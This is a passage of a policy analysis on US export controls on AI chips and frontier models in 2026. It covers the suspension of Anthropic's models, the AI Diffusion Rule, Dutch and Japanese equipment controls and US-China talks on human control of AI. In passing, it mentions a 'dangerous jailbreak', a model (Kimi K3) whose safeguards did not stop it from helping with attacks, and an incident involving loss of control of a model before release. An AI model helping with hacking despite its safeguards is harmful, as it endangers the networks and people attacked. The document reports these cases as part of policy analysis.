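In India, the most vocal reactions came from businesspeople. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* reports that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged the government to steer Indian organisations towards smaller, open Indian and Chinese models. Pratyush Kumar, head of the Indian AI developer Sarvam, argued that more countries should own their AI systems. Both men's companies are developing alternatives to American models.

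Competitors saw an opportunity in the suspension. In *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, Riehl (2026) reported that Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, said the company had received a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and many from governments. She gave no figures, and Cohere markets itself as the safe choice for customers who don't want to depend on American suppliers. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the suspension had also created an opening for Chinese developers, especially Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

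Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and say the order did lasting damage to trust. They cite three announcements that they call responses to American policy. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

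The advertising was certainly a response to the order, but the models can't have been. A model like GLM-5.2 takes months to train and test, so Z.ai must have been nearly ready to release it before anyone in Washington wrote the letter. The order may have affected the release date, and it gave the Chinese company a good sales pitch.

Their figures on Chinese models have a similar problem, because most of the shift toward those models began long before June, and low prices and free weights are enough to explain much of it. On OpenRouter, where software developers choose among many models, the Chinese open-weight share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built models on Qwen. But OpenRouter's users can change models far more easily than a bank or ministry that has built its systems around one supplier.

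The documented effects are therefore limited to the interruption, the lawsuit, Anthropic's new commitments and a burst of official complaints and commercial enquiries. It is reasonable to infer that customers have lost trust, because they now know that Washington can cut off access to a model overnight. Better evidence of lost trust would be cancelled contracts, new government purchasing rules or a fall in American companies' share of foreign spending on AI. Even then, analysts would have to separate the order's effect from that of cheaper Chinese models.

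### Whether customers have somewhere else to go

Europe has no substitute for American suppliers, even if it is angry at them. The Decoder quotes several European researchers who agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus, covering models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and Fable. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats on trade.

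Practical obstacles support Röttger's view, at least for the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity to run them. Vembu made a similar point about India, saying that the newest models cost huge sums to train and that the chips are under American restrictions. He would rather the government spent tens of billions of dollars on something else.

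Downloading a Chinese open-weight model is much cheaper, and nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch it off. Its users still depend on a Chinese company for the next version, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against assuming that companies will keep giving their weights away. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, which matters most in cyber defence. A government might therefore keep an open model in reserve while still paying for an American one. American developers would then lose some bargaining power, but not necessarily many customers.

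### The AI Diffusion Rule

Allies had complained about American AI controls well before June 2026. In the last days of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. The administration aimed to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States or close to its allies.

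| Group | Examples | Access to the best AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore | A national cap, with exceptions |
| About two dozen countries under arms embargoes | China, Russia | Almost none |

The rule capped each country in the middle group at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count towards the cap, so it would hardly have affected universities and most businesses. Cloud companies from the United States or a close partner could build more if they passed security checks, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted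 exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but not open weights.

Nvidia, which had a lot of money at stake, said the rule would harm innovation and weaken American leadership. Governments objected to how the rule ranked them. It put ten members of the European Union (EU) in the top group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, which was awkward because goods move freely between EU members. The European Commission protested in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Virkkunen said almost the same thing 17 months later.

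In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of it would have taken effect. The Commerce Department complained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by Just Security. In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still described it as a rule that the administration had chosen not to enforce.

Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, so its critics' figures were forecasts, and nobody can know how many sales would have been lost or how many countries would have turned to Huawei. The rule did insult the countries in its middle group, but Washington withdrew it quickly, which should have limited the damage. The June order partly reversed that benefit by treating Britain and Japan exactly like China, which even the Diffusion Rule hadn't done.

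### Dutch and Japanese machines

The United States has also asked its allies to give up sales. The most advanced chipmaking machines come mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so an American ban achieves little if the others keep selling. Crosignani and colleagues mention that listed Chinese companies bought more machines from ASML while American suppliers faced restrictions.

By 2019, Washington had persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In early 2023 it reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments on older equipment. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's less advanced machines in September, and added two more models a year later. Washington has leverage in such talks because many foreign machines contain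 American parts or technology, which lets it claim authority over their export.

Allied companies lose Chinese sales and repair contracts because of the restrictions, and their governments have to deal with Beijing's response. In the summer of 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. The cost to the manufacturers is hard to measure. ASML's total sales kept growing, partly because Chinese customers bought machines early in case the rules tightened again and partly because the AI boom raised demand elsewhere. As with Nvidia, this growth doesn't show what the company would have earned without the restrictions.

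The burden also looks unfair when Washington changes its mind. An ally that gives up sales of chipmaking machines to slow China's chip industry has reason to complain if the United States then sells China H200 chips and collects a 25% tariff on them. Each decision may make sense on its own, since machines help China for longer than chips do, but the Dutch government still has to explain to ASML why it should lose business in China while Nvidia gains it.

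### Why allies might accept some of the cost

Unrestricted exports would create risks for allies too. Chips sent to a friendly country can end up in China, as American officials suspect happened through Megaspeed in Singapore. All five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 rule were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so the earlier rule addressed a real problem, though clumsily. Few people think Portugal was a likely route for smuggling chips to China, and a narrower rule could have covered the risky destinations without offending the rest of Europe.

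Allies also benefit if denial works. A Chinese model that can break into American networks can also break into Japanese and European ones, and allies pay nothing for the American share of the effort to delay it. Allied governments have often agreed with the aim. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their rules after heavy American pressure, but both also have their own reasons to worry about Chinese espionage and military power.

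The same argument works only partly for access to models. Keeping an unsafe version of Mythos away from criminals protects a hospital in Lyon as much as one in Chicago, but shutting out the people who defend the Lyon hospital makes it less safe. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that the Commission recognised that the new models were dangerous but also considered them important for cyber defence. The partial easing of 26 June didn't help most European defenders, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American ones that run or protect critical infrastructure.

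Restrictions seem to harm alliances least when Washington agrees on them with its partners in advance and limits them to buyers who pose a particular risk. Reaching agreement takes time, and a government that has just learned of a dangerous jailbreak may think it has only hours. The government could still exempt allied security agencies and known defenders from an emergency order on the first day, because a list of trusted users doesn't depend on the details of the emergency.

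### The costs compared

| Cost | Who bears it | How well anyone has measured it | Whether the government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to listed Chinese customers | American suppliers, their workers and shareholders | Well for listings up to 2022, poorly for the later chip rules | Only partly, because the customers have found Chinese suppliers |
| Less money for research | Chip and equipment companies | Hardly at all | Partly, through subsidies |
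| Revenue forgone through pacing | AI developers, their investors and waiting customers | Not measured | Mostly, if competitors slow down too |
| Sudden loss of a model | The developer and its users everywhere | Dates and scope well, money lost poorly | Yes for access, within weeks |
| Foreign staff shut out of their work | Laboratories and the staff themselves | Length known, effect on research unknown | Yes, unless people leave |
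| Caps on chips for friendly countries | Countries in the middle group, chip sellers | Forecasts only, since the rule never took effect | Yes, and Washington did so |
| Lost sales of chipmaking machines | Dutch and Japanese companies | Poorly, because demand elsewhere grew | Partly, but not once China makes its own machines |
| Chinese retaliation | Allied and American manufacturers | Partly, through prices and shortages | Only if Beijing agrees |
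| Lost trust in American suppliers | American AI exporters and diplomats | Mostly statements and enquiries | Slowly, if at all |

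## How governments have weighed the two in practice

Congress has told officials what to consider before restricting exports of a new technology, but it hasn't told them to compare a rival's access with the technology's own dangers. Presidents have ranked the two dangers in strategies, orders and speeches, usually without explaining how.

### The statutory criteria

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When officials decide which "emerging and foundational" technologies to control, they must take account of three things, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*:

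1. "the development of emerging and foundational technologies in foreign countries"
2. any effect the controls "may have on the development of such technologies in the United States"
3. how well the controls would work at "limiting the proliferation of emerging and foundational technologies to foreign countries"

BIS later stopped labelling individual technologies "emerging" or "foundational", because sorting them had sometimes delayed controls. It still applies the three criteria, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

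The first and third criteria help officials estimate how much a control would reduce rival acquisition, and the second covers one of the control's drawbacks. Congress didn't specify how much weight each criterion should get, so officials can comply by considering a large drawback and accepting it. The act's stated purposes include preventing terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, which lets officials use export controls against some kinds of misuse. But the criteria don't apply when an American developer loses control of a model at home, because nothing has been exported.

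### What export controls escape

Congress also wrote, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), that the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Outsiders can do little to enforce this. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and, if sued, show a court that its decision was reasonable, but Congress exempted most decisions under the act from all of these duties. However, the process for identifying emerging technologies must include a public comment period, and a company facing a civil fine can have a hearing. BIS also often invites comments on a rule already in force.

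The White House reviews the costs and benefits of rules under a 1993 executive order, not under the act. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of civilian goods, so important chip rules still go to the White House. However, BIS seldom publishes a detailed estimate of what a rule will cost and how much it will improve security. A private letter to one company doesn't get even the White House review, because the order covers only rules that apply generally.

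Commerce used such a letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. The act allows interim controls by letter, but apparently only for technologies that officials have already identified through the process with public comment. A company challenging the letter could argue that officials had not done this for Fable 5. Commerce had also cited its rule on foreign military intelligence services, so the letter might survive anyway.

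The courts are unlikely to examine export controls closely. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) found only one legal challenge to how the government had applied the act since 2018. FedEx objected to being fined for carrying restricted goods in customers' packages even when it didn't know what was inside. The court asked only whether the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and FedEx lost there and on appeal.

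Some of this freedom has a good security reason, because a rival's companies can learn from a public proposal what to stockpile, as happened with memory chips in 2024. But the government can also drop a control without showing that it has considered the danger. Commerce announced by press release in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress's auditors at GAO concluded a year later, in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had still not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

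### Cremean's narrower test

Cremean, a law student at Berkeley and former Marine Corps officer, applied the three criteria to AI. She concluded that hardware controls bring small short-term benefits and may backfire later, and that most software controls wouldn't work.

She would restrict AI products only where their military uses outweigh their civilian ones, as with software that finds military targets in satellite pictures. She thinks the controls should be narrow and short-term, and that before adopting one, officials should check that allies will cooperate and that rivals can't steal the product, copy it or buy it elsewhere. If the product is already widely available, she would rather the United States tried to dominate the market. She also wants each temporary control to come with a domestic research programme that has measurable goals, since a delay is wasted if American companies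 don't use it.

Cremean overstates the cost of the chip controls. She attributes a $130 billion loss in market value to the rules of October 2022, but Crosignani and colleagues measured that loss across export-control listings of Chinese customers from 2010 to 2022. Her doubts about software controls are better founded for open weights, which anyone can copy, than for a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can end access.

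The bigger problem is that frontier models are general-purpose. The same Mythos skill helps both defenders and attackers, and most of the model's possible uses are civilian, so her test would probably leave it uncontrolled. Her idea of checking effectiveness is more useful, though a long public study before a rule takes effect would give buyers time to stockpile. BIS could instead publish an evaluation a year after each rule takes effect. Congress has already told BIS to assess the effect of controls on American competitiveness "on an ongoing basis".

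### The American record

The table gives a reading of the main American decisions since 2024.

| Decision | Danger ranked first | Trade-off acknowledged | Left unweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Neither | Speed against responsible use | What to do when a safety test threatens the lead |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rival acquisition | Regulation against innovation | How far exports and open weights add to misuse |
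| Order on cyber review, 2 June 2026 | The technology's own, for hacking | Security against competitiveness | Loss of control before release |
| Rejection of mandatory pacing, September 2026 | Rival acquisition | Guardrails against leadership | How many months of lead a delay would cost |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | The technology's own, if developers needn't slow down | Almost none | What follows a bad audit |
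| Chip rule and talks with China, November 2026 | Both, through separate measures | Cooperation against competition | Whether each measure weakens the other |

President Biden's memorandum came closest to treating the two dangers equally. He told agencies to adopt AI quickly, protect American developers from foreign spies and make it easier for skilled foreign researchers to work in the United States. He also asked the government's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models before release, if their developers agreed. A companion framework kept people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration assumed that safety and speed support each other, which is sometimes true, but it gave little guidance for cases where they conflict, such as when a test finds a dangerous ability in a model three months ahead of China's best.

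The title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, strongly suggests that the administration ranked the threat from rivals above the dangers of the technology itself. But the plan also included tests for hacking and biological risks, screening of DNA orders and research on controlling AI. It encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, partly so that American models would become the world's standard, but did not estimate how much this would help criminals or Chinese developers.

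The June 2026 order marked a change of direction, which Mondaq (2026) attributes to the arrival of new frontier models. The order covered early government access to models, the defence of federal systems and the prosecution of people who use AI for hacking, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about competitiveness, and that the final version cut the government's review from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, so little else seems to have changed after that.

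The shorter review probably helped companies' revenue more than it helped the country's lead in AI, because developers can keep working on their next model while a release is delayed. The administration seems to have assumed, without checking, that a delay that hurt companies financially also hurt national security.

The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used a secret letter to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

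In the September dispute over pacing, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He repeated much of this in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of a technology he considered "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". He evidently saw some danger in the technology, but neither he nor his allies compared how many months a particular safeguard would take with how many months of lead the United States had.

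Two weeks after rejecting pacing, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could catch some of the failures behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI missed its own early warnings. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could still release a model after a bad audit, and a competitor that hadn't signed would face no audit.

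### Talking to China while restricting it

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent didn't say whether the channel was working.

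The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American rule on rented compute appeared. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, which the White House published, that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but neither side could easily hold the other to it. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

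The administration was therefore acting on both dangers in the same week. This is some evidence that denial and talks can coexist, though the talks had produced no major agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Washington hasn't explained what it would do if Beijing retaliated by refusing to report an accident. It also hasn't addressed the risk that a good method for measuring a model's hacking ability might help a Chinese developer improve that ability.

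Congress has also dealt with the two dangers separately. The distillation bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April and the chip bills Amodei supports are about China. A bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework for AI at home and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Developers would spend less complying with one national framework than with many state ones, but a weak one would remove safeguards that states had already passed. In the House, export controls and domestic AI rules normally go to different committees, so no single committee has to decide how much of the US lead over China to give up for a safeguard.

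### China's choices

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and that Americans can't refuse to regulate on the grounds that China doesn't.

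They are right that rules exist, but the assessment deals mostly with other dangers. The technical standard that Chinese regulators issued for it in 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model can comply with censorship rules and still be good at breaking into computers, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

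The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Beijing has accepted delays to control what its citizens read, which shows that it will trade speed for a kind of safety it values. It is much less certain that it would accept a similar delay to prevent loss of control of AI.

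By pushing for domestic chips, Beijing gives priority to a different version of the rival danger, that the United States will cut off supplies. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the H200, which Graylin and Rosenwasser regard as the clearest sign that China isn't sprinting towards AGI, since a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. That seems right about a short sprint, but a government that expected a long contest might also accept weaker models now in return for chips that Washington can't withhold later. Beijing has partly recognised the harm to its own developers by letting some of them buy limited quantities of the H200.

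Beijing's proposals for global AI governance give more prominence to the technology's own dangers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, and China published a plan that combined safety with wider access to AI for poorer countries. Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control. Wider access would also help Chinese companies sell abroad and weaken the case for American export controls, so Beijing gives up little by asking for it. Accepting inspectors in its data centres or no longer publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking would be a harder test of China's commitment, and its proposals contain little assessment of what it would lose by taking either step.

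### What drove the choices

Threat assessments explain part of the American shift towards broad controls. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that American policy depends on how easily officials can tell China's civilian technology from its military technology. In the 1990s officials generally approved sales to civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese armed forces. That policy works only if civilian buyers don't pass the technology to the military. Officials trusted the distinction less as the Communist Party gained influence over private companies and Xi tied civilian industry more closely to the armed forces. In October 2022 they moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting sales of advanced chips to the whole country.

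Kot's account fits the timing, and it explains how American officials could say they were targeting only the Chinese military while damaging much of China's technology industry. But it rests on one case, as Kot acknowledges. Officials might have started to see military links they had previously ignored because they had come to fear China for other reasons, such as its growing economy. The account also doesn't fit the H200 decision well, because the Trump administration loosened that control without claiming that Chinese companies had become more independent of the state.

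Shocks have changed when governments act more than how they rank the two threats. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Cremean writes that people could conclude from R1 either that export controls had failed and pushed Chinese developers to innovate, or that the controls needed more time and stricter enforcement. Washington's reversal over the H20 chip that year suggests that it acted on both conclusions. Mythos had a clearer effect in 2026, probably because it showed a danger to American networks that officials could not blame on China alone.

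Companies with opposed interests have each won something. Nvidia got permission to sell the H200, while Anthropic got tighter limits on China's use of rented compute. Developers who opposed long reviews got a shorter one. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump's change of mind in May reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The timing suggests that they influenced him but doesn't prove it, since he already disliked regulation. Lobbying explains the details of these decisions better than their general direction, since it didn't stop the executive order, and Huang's success with the H200 didn't stop the chip rule of November 2026.

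Rivalry inside the government explains some of the reversals. The June order followed months of reported debate in the administration between people worried about AI-assisted hacking and those with other aims, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). The Commerce Department has conflicting duties because it both promotes and restricts American exports. The Straits Times reported that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November chip curbs after Bessent complained that Commerce was too slow. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the paper that Beijing now needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Companies find it hard to plan around a policy that depends on which department has the most influence that month, and China has a reason to wait for a better offer.

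Elections probably matter more for rules at home than for policy towards China. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the changes in Congress after the November midterms wouldn't greatly alter Beijing's view of American policy, because the White House would still make the main decisions. New committee leaders can hold hearings and investigations that could force companies and officials to explain their choices. Some members want to go much further. Later that month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027. A ban would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so even a sympathetic Congress would struggle to enact one before the next presidential election.
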